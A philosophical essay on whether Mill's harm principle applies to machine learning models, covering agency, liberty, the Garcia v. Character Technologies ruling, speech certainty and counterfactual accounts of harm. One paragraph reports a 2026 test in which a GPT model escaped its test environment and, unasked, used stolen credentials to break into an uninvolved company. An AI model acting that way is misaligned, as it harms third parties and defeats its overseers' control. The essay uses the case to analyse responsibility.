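# Do machine learning models have enough agency for the harm principle to apply to them?

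## The harm principle, machine learning models and the question between them

The harm principle is a rule in political philosophy about when a society may use force or pressure against one of its members. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that others may exercise power over a person "against his will" only "to prevent harm to others". The twentieth-century philosopher of law Joel Feinberg gave the rule its present name. Courts and political parties still appeal to it, for instance in arguments about drug laws.

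Mill applied the harm principle to people. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that training adjusts on data or rewards, not from hand-written rules. Some of these programs now hurt people. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes American health software that steered extra care away from Black patients who needed it, because its designers had used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. Whether the harm principle applies to such a program depends on how closely the program resembles the people Mill had in mind, and on which part of the principle one uses.

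### What the principle limits and what it leaves free

Mill's subject is "Civil, or Social Liberty", meaning the limits on what society may do to an individual, and he sets free will aside at the start. Society can coerce people through legal penalties and through what Mill calls "the moral coercion of public opinion". In some respects Mill feared opinion more, because it reaches into the details of life and leaves fewer means of escape. A village that drives out a family for its religion violates the principle, just as a magistrate who fines them does.

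A person's own good does not justify compulsion. Neighbours who think a man drinks too much may argue and plead with him, but they may not lock up his bottles. This leaves much of life free. Mill includes thought, feeling and opinion, and the publishing of opinions; tastes, pursuits and the plan of one's life; and the freedom of adults to join together for any purpose that does not harm others. People are also free to act in ways that affect others who have agreed to it without force or deceit.

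The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that Mill distinguishes harm from mere offence. A harm sets back an important interest of a particular person, while an offence tends to be minor and brief. A risk of harm can be enough to justify interference, and presumably a smaller risk is enough when the possible harm is more serious. But damage to someone's interests does not always justify interference. A candidate who loses a job to a better candidate suffers a real loss, but Mill would not have the law prevent it. Even when the harm is clear, society has to ask whether interfering would do more damage than it prevents.

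How the harm principle applies also depends on the circumstances. In Mill's example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish a speaker who delivers the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. The example also applies to programs that mostly produce text, because the same sentence from a chatbot can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

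### How a language model comes to behave as it does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, explains that developers make a language model by training a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and training changes the weights until the outputs improve by some measure the developers have chosen. The developers do not write the model's sentences or rules for producing them.

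The first stage is pre-training. The network receives a stretch of text from a book, web page or other document and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then calculates a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of about 0.5, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The algorithm shifts the network's weights in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. The penalty measures how well the network predicts what people wrote, regardless of whether the text is true or kind.

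A network in this state continues documents. To make it act as an assistant, developers write a conversation as a dialogue and have the model complete the assistant's part, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). Further training then shapes those replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and a score for each answer determines how the weights change, so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct.

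Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, writes that training makes no use of a model's own sampled outputs. That is true of pre-training, where the network always predicts from text that already exists. But reinforcement learning does use them, so the weights of a current model depend partly on how its own earlier attempts turned out.

A trained model still yields only probabilities, and a separate step turns them into words. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1. There are several common ways to pick:

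- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, "mat".
- Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 2 it drops "moon" and draws between the other two at odds of two to one.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 it keeps the same two.
- Temperature, *T*, reshapes the whole distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At *T* = 0.5 "mat" rises to about 0.78 and "moon" falls to 0.02; at *T* = 2 they stand at 0.47 and 0.19.

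The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Unless the decoding is greedy, the selection is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, in that the company chose the process that makes some words likely and others rare, but not the particular words that a user reads. Keshet stresses that a draw from a distribution is chance, not choice. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a model has agency. Greedy decoding removes the chance and leaves every weight unchanged, so whether a model has agency must depend on something other than the random draw.

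A chatbot affects the world mainly through the people who read its output, while an AI agent acts more directly. To build an agent, developers connect a model to software called scaffolding, which supplies tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model writes commands to pursue it. The scaffolding carries out each command and returns the result as text, from which the model generates the next step. This can go on for many rounds with little human direction. Many models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, which helps them break a long task into smaller steps.

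Hilbert describes a 2026 cybersecurity test in which the operator switched off the safety filters of one of OpenAI's GPT models and told it to score well. Over four and a half days and some 17,600 recovered actions, the model got out of its test environment and, without being asked to, used stolen credentials to break into the systems of a company that had no part in the test.

### Causing a harm and being responsible for it

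The model was clearly one of the causes of that break-in, but whether it or anyone else was to blame is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the difference with a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, though blaming them seems inappropriate. Evidence about the wiring can confirm that they caused it, but only evidence about the person, such as a warning they had read and ignored, could show that they were to blame.

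The switch-flipper is an ordinary adult who lacked one piece of information. A young child who flipped the same switch would lack the capacity for judgment that blame requires, and even a warning might not make the child blameworthy. Keshet adds the case of someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, when the person's movements express no commitment of theirs. It is not obvious which of these a model most resembles. The break-in differs from the seizure in at least one respect, because its steps worked together towards a result. That does not settle whether the result was the model's own purpose in any sense that would support blame.

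### Three things that "the principle applies to a model" can mean

Someone who says the harm principle applies to a model may be making a claim about the model's liberty, the harm it does, or its duties. The 2026 break-in helps to distinguish these claims.

The first reading gives the model the liberty that Mill gave the individual, so people may limit its freedom only to prevent harm to others. The operator could stop the agent in the middle of its attack, because the attack damaged a third party. But a company could not retrain a harmless model just to make it cheaper to run or more polite, and it would have to justify every routine update as preventing harm to others. This reading assumes a good deal about the model, because Mill's rule concerns power used against someone's will, and he confined it to human beings "in the maturity of their faculties".

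The more modest claim about harm concerns what the model does and whether the result is the kind of harm that justifies interference. The break-in set back the affected company's interest in the security of its systems. If that setback counts as such harm, a government may order the operator to change how it runs such tests. Because the order restricts people, whose liberty nobody doubts, the model need not have any liberty.

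How much agency this second reading requires depends partly on an ambiguity in Mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow rule, under which society may restrain a person only to stop that person from harming others, from a wider one, under which society may restrain a person to prevent harm to others from any source. The two rules give different results when someone walks past a drowning child. It is hard to say that the passer-by harms the child, who would have drowned if nobody had come along. But the passer-by could prevent the harm, and Mill thought that the law may compel a rescue, which fits the wider rule better. Under that rule, the health software's skewed scores could justify interference even if a program never acts in any serious sense. The narrow rule would require a regulator to show that the people it restrains would themselves be doing the harm.

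Writers also disagree about what makes a loss a harm. Feinberg counts a setback as a harm only if it wrongs somebody, and some interpreters of Mill similarly require a violated right. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* rejects that interpretation and treats a violated right as sufficient for harm but not necessary. With a looser definition of harm, one has to establish less about a model before its effects count as harms.

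The claim about duty requires the most of the model, at least on the usual accounts. It holds both that the model itself has a duty not to harm and that others can rightly blame it for a breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "responsibility" sometimes just means an obligation, and that having an obligation differs from being open to blame for what one has done. The switch-flipper had a duty not to blow up the building but is not to blame for doing so. Anyone who accepts both parts of the claim treats the model as a moral agent. Keshet rejects this view, arguing that a responsible agent must be able to own its actions as commitments, defend them or repudiate them, and that language models cannot. Hilbert thinks that courts don't need to settle whether the model is a moral agent, because they can trace each harm back to people who chose the objective, the data and the setting.

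Each of these claims may need a different amount of agency, which is roughly the capacity to represent one's surroundings, have goals and act to reach them. Some may require only that a system pursue goals it was given, while others may require grounded agency, in which the system has meanings and goals of its own. People already treat the claims separately with toddlers. Parents may stop a toddler from hitting a baby, though few people would blame the toddler for trying, and Mill also allows them to make the toddler wear a coat for the child's own good. Similarly, interfering with a model's behaviour could be justified even if the model is not a moral agent and nobody can rightly blame it.

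Whether anyone can harm a model depends on whether it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, rather than on what it can do or be held responsible for. A newborn baby has interests long before it can carry out a plan or have obligations to anyone.

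## Whether a model has a liberty that the principle protects

A newborn has interests but not the liberty that Mill defends. Mill limits his doctrine to "human beings in the maturity of their faculties". He excludes children and young people below the legal age of adulthood, whom others must protect even from their own actions. He also excludes the peoples of what he called backward societies, or "barbarians".

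The word "human" would exclude every machine learning model. But Mill's reason for the limit is that liberty is useful only among people whom free and equal discussion can improve. If that capacity is what counts, a non-human that had it might qualify. A chatbot can look persuadable because it often changes its answer when a user argues with it. But the argument usually leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next user talks to the same model.

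### A capacity test and its abuse

It is hard to say how much capacity is enough. *On Becoming an Adult* (Franklin-Hall, 2013) reviews several tests philosophers have proposed for telling adults from children, such as the ability to stand back from one's desires and choose by lasting values. A demanding version excludes many ordinary adults, who take irrational risks and never question the values they grew up with, while a version that requires only that a person not be a psychopath includes most teenagers. Franklin-Hall concludes that age itself matters, because control early in a life intrudes less on that life as a whole. That may be right about people, but it gives little guidance about a model, which doesn't develop from a child into an adult.

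Mill's other exclusion shows the risk of letting people apply such a test when they profit from the result. He worked for 35 years at the East India Company, through which Britain ruled much of India, and he accepted despotism as a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. *John Stuart Mill, Children's Liberty, and the Unraveling of Autonomy* (2017) notes that many scholars have criticised this part of his theory. Mill applied the test to whole peoples, so even an Indian scholar failed it. He also didn't say exactly what a society had to do to pass, and an empire that judges its own subjects has an incentive to keep finding them unready.

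A company that owns a model has a similar stake in the answer, since owning the model would be harder to justify if it had a protected liberty. This is a good reason to let outsiders apply the test and to state beforehand what would count as passing, but it isn't evidence that any current model would pass. Indians could plainly reason, argue and run their own affairs, and the officials who denied it were wrong about facts in front of them, whereas the facts about models are in dispute.

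### Mill's reasons for liberty, tried on a model

Mill was a utilitarian and did not base liberty on a natural right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utilitarians judge institutions by how well they promote human, or perhaps sentient, happiness. Mill therefore defends liberty by the good it does, and one can ask whether it would do the same good for a model.

Mill argues that adults usually know their own good better than anyone else does, because they are best acquainted with their own goals, feelings and circumstances. An outsider who interferes therefore tends to do it "wrongly and in the wrong place". Critics have long thought this too generous to the average adult, and Franklin-Hall cites psychological research showing that people predict their own future feelings rather badly. For a model, it is unclear whether there is any good to know about. A chatbot's statements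 about what it wants are weak evidence, because they change with the developer's instructions. If it is instructed to play a lonely sailor, it expresses a sailor's wishes. It is also unclear whose good would be at issue when one set of weights is running in thousands of conversations at once.

Mill also thinks that choosing is good for the chooser, even when the choice is poor. People strengthen their judgment and self-control by making their own decisions, and let these powers weaken when they merely follow custom. He writes that human nature is "not a machine to be built after a model" but a tree. Most deployed models gain nothing of this kind from use, because their weights stay fixed while they run. In reinforcement learning, a model's own attempts do change it, which is closer to what Mill describes, but the developers determine the direction of that change by choosing what to reward.

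The contrast with people is less sharp than the tree suggests. *Children's Liberty and the Unraveling of Autonomy* (2017, title shortened) argues that discipline and socialisation in childhood leave nobody with the independence that Mill prescribes for adults. If adults are also partly products of other people's rewards and corrections, training alone cannot disqualify a model. Still, an adult can reject an upbringing and live differently for decades, and Mill wants to protect this later part of life.

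Mill's remaining argument is that other people benefit when someone tries an unusual way of living. He calls these attempts experiments, and neighbours can see how they turn out and copy the good ones. This argument applies to models better than his others do, since researchers learn a great deal by watching what models do without exact instructions. But researchers can get this benefit by running a model in a closed test environment and switching it off afterwards, so the argument supports their freedom to experiment and gives the model no claim to be left alone. People can also learn little from a model's behaviour about whether a way of life would suit a human being.

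Many liberals would add that interfering with adults for their own good is wrong, whatever its effect on their happiness, because it denies their standing as equals with authority over their own lives. Franklin-Hall finds this view more convincing than Mill's. Young children can find restraint frustrating, but they can't yet find it demeaning, because they have no settled conception of themselves to express in what they do. A model would also need such a conception for this reason to apply to it, and producing text that describes one is not enough to show that it has one.

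On present evidence, none of these reasons gives much support to a liberty for current models. If a model falls below the threshold, the harm principle does not protect it from interference. Its developer may retrain it to be more polite, or delete it to save money, without showing that it would otherwise have harmed anyone. There are still limits on how people may treat it. Children also fall below Mill's threshold, but he thought the law should protect them from cruel parents. If a model could suffer, its suffering would count against some ways of treating it, even if it had no claim to liberty.

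### The people whom a restriction reaches

Restricting a model usually also restricts the people who build it, use it or read its output, most of whom are adults with the mature faculties that Mill requires. A law that forbade chatbots to discuss abortion would not deprive the chatbots of anything they were entitled to, but it would keep millions of adults from reading answers they had asked for.

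Mill calls trade a social act, so society may regulate how a company makes and sells its goods without infringing the liberty he defends. But he objects to laws meant to make a product hard to obtain, such as a ban on alcohol, because they infringe the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. By this reasoning, a company that sells a chatbot has a weaker complaint about restrictions than its customers do. A hobbyist who trains a small model at home and sells nothing also has a stronger complaint than the company, because the hobbyist is simply following a taste.

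American courts have started to face a version of this problem under the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. The amendment differs from the harm principle in that it protects much speech that does harm and restrains only the state, whereas Mill also worried about public opinion. Courts use state power when they make a company pay for what its chatbot wrote, so they have to ask whose freedom, if anyone's, the payment would limit.

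### The ruling in Garcia

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people chat with characters generated by a language model. He became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

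Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on that request in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). She first held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her precedents included a case in which the Supreme Court allowed a licensed beer vendor to challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young male customers. She added in a footnote that the chatbot itself had no such right because it is not a "person", citing a case about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the owners claimed that free speech exempted him from a business licence rule.

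The company still had to show that there was speech for its users to receive. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway replied that the company had to explain how the two were alike, and that the defendants had not said why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that an algorithm designed to delete posts that take a particular position carries out a human choice to exclude a message. If the owners instead tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful", and the tool determines what that means, it is less clear that any human has made such a choice. Conway thought the chatbot's output was more like the second example, and said she was "not prepared" to call it speech so early in the lawsuit.

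Conway's refusal to decide was narrow. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, and Conway could have returned to the question once she had evidence about how the app worked, but she never did. No appeals court has reviewed the ruling either. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling at once, as the free speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit.

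The argument has since continued in other cases. A widow has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By October 2026 the two sides were also disputing whether the First Amendment protects the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose made a distinction similar to Barrett's, treating a platform's blocking of speech as protected and its recommending of speech as unprotected. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises this result.

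### Speech certainty

Barrett asked whether a human being had made the choice. Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, develop a rule that would answer her. They argue that words count as speech only if the speaker knows with certainty, at the moment of speaking, what the words are. The speaker may still choose them badly, and listeners may misunderstand them. A programmer who writes all the rules of a traditional program can know its output in this way. In machine learning, the rules come from training rather than from the programmer, and the predictions they yield are sometimes wrong.

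Austin and Levy give the example of a platform that bans hate speech and relies on a model to remove it. The model will miss some posts, so the platform will publish some of what it meant to exclude, without knowing when or where. They conclude that a model's output is not its programmer's speech and that the First Amendment does not protect it. This reasoning applies to chatbots at least as well as to social media, because nobody at Character Technologies knew what the character would write to Setzer.

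The problem doesn't come from random sampling. Austin and Levy count the output of hand-written code as certain in their sense even when the code has a random element, presumably because the programmer knows every message it could produce. A language model that always takes the most probable token uses no randomness, but its makers still can't predict what it will write.

Hilbert doubts whether human speech meets the standard either, because brain activity often precedes a person's awareness of intending to act by a few hundred milliseconds. This does not seem to damage the rule much, since it requires speakers to know their words as they utter them, not beforehand. A bigger gap is that the rule applies only to the programmer, even though a user who asks a chatbot for a letter to a newspaper, and reads the draft before sending it, knows exactly what the letter says.

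Other opponents of protecting AI output give more weight to the people who use or receive it. Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, thinks it simpler to say that output is unprotected when it is generated because it isn't human, but notes that a connection to a user or receiver can change that. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that nobody communicates anything when a system like ChatGPT generates text. He still accepts that the First Amendment applies, less stringently, when the government burdens people's speech by regulating the tools they use for it.

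### The case from readers' rights

The strongest reply to speech certainty relies on the rights of listeners, so it doesn't need a speaker. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, argues that Conway should have begun with the machine's audience instead of the machine. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver foreign "communist political propaganda". The senders were foreign governments, whose own right to free speech was doubtful, but the people waiting for their post had rights of their own. Similarly, the decision about Blackie denied rights to the cat but left open whether someone who wanted to hear the cat had any. On this view, the court should ask whether the text that reached the user carried meaning for that user.

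Mill would probably have agreed with this. His main complaint about silencing an opinion is that it robs the human race, including people who disagree with the opinion and lose the chance to test their own views against it. That loss is the same whether a person or a program wrote the words. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a government that orders chatbots to recognise only two genders. The order would restrict what millions of people could read on a disputed question, even if everyone agreed that chatbots have no rights.

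Readers' rights could also protect too much, because almost any rule about a chatbot affects what somebody reads, and a company could invoke its users' rights against every consumer protection law. Dobson Santiago would therefore protect the ideas a chatbot conveys and leave its functional design open to regulation, including whether it checks users' ages. Conway divided Garcia's product claims in much the same way. But Dobson Santiago concedes that the distinction is hard to maintain for a companion chatbot, since a design that keeps a lonely teenager talking through intimate, manipulative messages consists largely of what those messages say. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* also points out that the First Amendment does not shield defamation or incitement, and incitement is roughly what Mill's speaker commits outside the corn dealer's house.

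Setzer's age makes *Garcia* an unusual test of the readers' case, at least for a follower of Mill. At 14 he was below Mill's threshold, so the law could have kept him off the app for his own good without infringing his liberty. American law gives minors more liberty than Mill does, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling them violent video games. JURIST reports that Character.AI has since barred users under 18 from open-ended chat, but adults can still talk to the same characters. Under Mill's principle, a law that closed the app to everyone would need a justification other than the risk those adults pose to themselves.

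## Whether a harm must be somebody's act

Under Mill's principle, the usual justification for a restriction is harm to other people. A program can leave people worse off, as the American health software did. But some philosophers think a loss counts as a harm only if somebody caused it, or even only if somebody did wrong. If they are right, a program that is not an agent can't harm anyone by itself, however much damage results from running it.

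### One broken leg and several causes

Suppose a man breaks his leg at home. The fracture is the same whether an earthquake brought down the ceiling, an escaped tiger knocked him over, a three-year-old pushed a heavy toy down the stairs as he climbed them, or a building company saved money on the staircase.

Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* defines harm as the invasion of a person's interest. A person has an interest in something if they gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Nearly everyone has an interest in health, because most other plans depend on it, but only someone who has made a book a serious goal has an interest in finishing it. In a footnote, Feinberg explains that nature or bad luck can block or defeat an interest, but only human beings, acting "singly or in groups and organizations", can "invade" one. He accepts that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary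 sense of the word, but not in the sense that lawyers usually need.

By this wording the earthquake and the tiger do not invade the man's interest in his health, while the building company does. The child is a human being, so the wording seems to include her too. Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others* (1984) defines harm differently. Tahzib points out in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that Feinberg saw that some setbacks, such as losses in fair competition, violate nobody's rights, and defined a harm as "a wrongfully set-back interest". By the later definition, a three-year-old who doesn't understand what a heavy toy can do has set back the man's interest but has not harmed him, because she has not wronged him.

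The later rule probably also explains why Feinberg mentioned human beings. As far as anyone knows, only human beings owe each other anything, so only they can wrong each other. If that is the reason, the rule excludes the youngest humans and could include something that is not human.

Under Feinberg's early wording, a model belongs with the earthquake and the tiger, because it is neither a human being nor a group of them. It behaves more like the tiger, since its steps in the 2026 break-in worked together towards a result, much as a tiger's do when it stalks something. But a tiger's skill at hunting makes no difference to Feinberg's classification, because the tiger has no duty to leave the man alone. A model could harm someone in Feinberg's later sense only if it could wrong them, and goal-directed behaviour alone does not show that it can.

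The comparison with companies does not show that a model can wrong someone. People naturally say that a company wronged its customers, although it too has no mind of its own. But Feinberg's phrase refers to human beings who act together in an organisation. A building company has managers who can discuss whether to save money on a staircase and answer for the decision, whereas a model has no such members.

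The company matters more because what a model does may be the company's act. A firm can invade someone's interest through a program just as it can through a staircase. If the designers of the health software wrongly set back the interests of Black patients, Feinberg can call the result a harm without asking what kind of thing the software is. A developer is in a similar position to a zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open, except that the developer also shapes the model's behaviour by training it.

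Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, complain that writers on AI routinely treat harms and wrongs as the same thing. They write that an earthquake cannot wrong anybody, though shoddy construction can. They also give examples of harm without wrong that involve software. A program that predicts the best radiation dose for a cancer patient may lead to an injury even when everyone has treated the patient properly. Another program may justifiably select for redundancy an employee who then suffers badly from losing the job. They cite Feinberg in support, reading him as holding that harm in itself is not a moral notion. That reading fits his broader account of harm better than the definition he adopted for criminal law, which requires a wrong.

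### Whether the source changes the harm

In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) thinks that an avalanche harms its victim in the same sense as an attacker who inflicts a similar injury, and that other people have similar reasons to respond in both cases. She cites the legal scholar Scott Hershovitz for the opposite view, that harms must result from wrongs. The case of the man with the broken leg seems to support Shiffrin, because a neighbour who hears him shouting has a reason to call an ambulance before finding out whether the builder or the tiger is responsible.

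A case of theft also tests the two views. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, imagines a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars and is slightly harmed. If a thief had taken the money, the billionaire would also have been wronged, but not harmed any further. Shiffrin doubts that so small a loss harms a billionaire at all, but this disagreement is about the size of the loss, not its cause. Rabenberg also adopts the philosopher Ben Bradley's standards that a theory of harm should allow different sorts of beings to cause harm and should not assume that harming is morally wrong. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, similarly argues that a theory should cover a tree branch that falls on someone's shoulder, even though a branch is not an agent.

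Shiffrin allows for exceptions, since some harms may be harms only because of their source, and others may be far worse when a person caused them out of malice. These exceptions could matter for programs that produce text. If a friend tells a man that his poems are worthless, part of the injury is learning that the friend despises his work. A chatbot that generates the same sentence may not despise anything, so that part of the injury may be missing, although the man may still believe the verdict and stop writing. The exceptions make little difference to the harms that worry regulators most, such as a wrong dose of radiation, which burns just as badly whether a person or a program set it.

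### Causing harm and preventing it

Mill's principle is about power over people, so nobody needs it to justify shooting the tiger. It becomes relevant when preventing the damage requires restraining a person. As the drowning child showed, Mill's words allow a narrow rule and a wider one about whom society may restrain. Under the narrow rule, which D. G. Brown proposed in 1972, society may restrain only conduct that itself causes harm. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* calls this the harm-causation view. A refined version also covers conduct that risks harm or belongs to a type that tends to cause it. Under the wider rule, the general-prevention view, which David Lyons proposed in 1979, the restraint need only prevent harm.

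Tunick (2024), in *J.S. Mill's Puzzling Position on Prostitution and his Harm Principle*, defends a version of Brown's view with evidence from the Contagious Diseases Acts, 1860s laws that restricted prostitutes to limit sexually transmitted disease. Mill told a Royal Commission in 1870 that he opposed the laws. He objected especially that they targeted the women, when their male clients were the ones infecting people who had not agreed to the risk. Tunick concludes that Mill would restrain only the people who are the "morally relevant cause" of a harm, even if restraining others would also prevent it.

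*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* replies that Mill objected to singling the women out. He thought that if the state examined anyone, it should examine both men and women, or only the men. Mill also thought the law should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty, although other people commit the crimes the policeman fails to stop. He wanted stronger measures against people who buy stolen goods, because without buyers there could be no professional thieves. These cases are good evidence that Mill would let society restrain people other than the last person in a chain of causes. They are weaker evidence for Lyons, because the buyers contribute to the thefts. Someone could still hold that society may restrain only people who are part of the sequence that leads to the harm.

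The disagreement is sharpest when no person is the source of the harm. Suppose an earthquake has buried a street and the city wants to take a farmer's tractor to dig people out. On Lyons's view, the city may take the tractor because doing so prevents deaths. On the harm-causation view, it may not, unless refusing to help counts as causing the deaths. Mill suggests that people can cause harm by inaction, but many philosophers think that someone who merely refuses to help allows harm rather than causing it.

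People are always involved when a model causes harm, because somebody trained it and somebody switched it on. The harm-causation view is easier to apply to these people if the model is not an agent. Tunick suggests that someone who incites a crime counts as its proximate cause if no other agent's decision comes in between. If the model in the 2026 break-in was not an agent, no such decision came between the operator who set it to work and the company whose systems it entered. If it was an agent, the operator could try to compare itself to the author of a pamphlet, whose readers make up their own minds. A developer who wants to avoid regulation therefore has some reason to describe its models as agents, although doing so would make it harder to deny the models a protected liberty. When a user follows a chatbot's dangerous advice, the developer can point to the user's decision whether or not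 the chatbot is an agent.

The two views also differ about people less directly involved in the harm. Suppose that during the break-in a regulator had ordered the owner of a data centre to cut the power to the operator's rented computers. Lyons could allow this without first asking about the owner's role. Tunick would have to ask whether the owner was a morally relevant cause of the attack, and an owner who knew nothing about it probably was not. An engineer who turns up drunk to a job monitoring an AI agent is in almost the same position as Mill's policeman who is drunk on duty.

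### Harm as a moral verdict

Both views of Mill use the word "harm", so they depend on whether we can recognise a harm before deciding who owes what to whom. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought we cannot. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one can harm a person "by denying him what is due to him", even if this leaves the person no worse off than before. On this view, a father who never pays the child support he owes harms his child, though the child has lost nothing it had.

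According to Tahzib, Raz's argument implies that we need a theory of people's rights and duties before we can tell whether an action is harmful. But that theory would already settle whether to interfere, leaving the harm principle with nothing to explain. Tahzib accepts this and treats the principle as shorthand for a complete theory of justice. Read this way, the principle is very flexible. Raz used it to defend a state that promotes good ways of living. Tahzib shows that a supporter of seat-belt laws could also use it, in a way Mill would hardly have recognised, by claiming that the government owes people protection from their own lapses and harms them if it fails to provide it.

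Feinberg's definition is moralised too, but he relies on fifteen maxims about which setbacks count, rather than on a theory of justice. One excludes losses the victim consented to, and another excludes injuries that normally harmless conduct does to an abnormally vulnerable person. Tahzib objects that nothing explains why these maxims belong on the list and others do not. The maxim about vulnerable people also fits chatbots badly. A shopkeeper who makes a mild joke cannot be expected to know that it will devastate one customer, but a company that sends similar messages to millions of people can be sure that some of them are vulnerable.

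The case for a non-moral reading of harm rests partly on Mill's text. Mill used disappointed competitors, such as the losing job candidate, to warn against interfering with every harm. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues that this warning makes sense only if the competitors' losses are harms. Mill also writes that people can hurt others without violating their rights, and that public opinion may then punish the offenders, though the law may not. He counts the pressure of opinion as coercion, which only harm can justify, so these hurts must be harms too.

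Gardner adds in *What is Harming?* that Mill makes harm necessary but not sufficient for interference, so a liberal can defend offensive speech without claiming that it never harms anyone. This seems right, and it removes much of the motive for making wrongdoing part of the definition of harm.

The choice between the two readings matters most when a program injures someone and nobody is at fault. Suppose the developers of a radiation program tested it carefully and the hospital followed every guideline, but an error nobody could have foreseen burned a patient. Nobody denied the patient anything they were owed, so Raz would struggle to call the burn a harm. On the non-moral reading it clearly is one, and society may then ask whether restricting the program would do more good than damage. In practice, the two readings may soon lead to the same result. Once doctors know about the error, a hospital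 that keeps using the program without correcting it probably fails in its duty, so Raz could also support a restriction before the next patient arrives.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

Philosophers who want a non-moral definition of harm usually state it in terms of events, which include earthquakes as well as actions. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) describes the two leading accounts. On the counterfactual account, an event harms people exactly when they would have fared better without it, while on the causal account it harms them exactly when it makes them worse off. The accounts can give different results when something else was about to do the same damage. In Gardner's example, Smith breaks Jones's knees with a baseball bat, and Brown would have broken them if Smith had not. Jones would have been no better off without Smith's attack, but Smith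 still caused the injury.

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), turned the counterfactual account into a formula that a computer can use. Let *a* be the action taken, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. The harm done, compared with some default action *ā*, is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

The sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that might have followed the default action (the paper uses an integral to include continuous outcomes). *P* is the probability that the default would have led to *y*\*, given what actually happened, and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The "max" sets the term to zero for outcomes that would have been worse for the person, so they do not cancel out any harm.

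Richens and his colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A rival treatment cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. The survival rates are identical, but the deaths differ. Among 100 patients, one would expect the following:

| | Survive | Die | Die but would have lived untreated | Live but would have died untreated |
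|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

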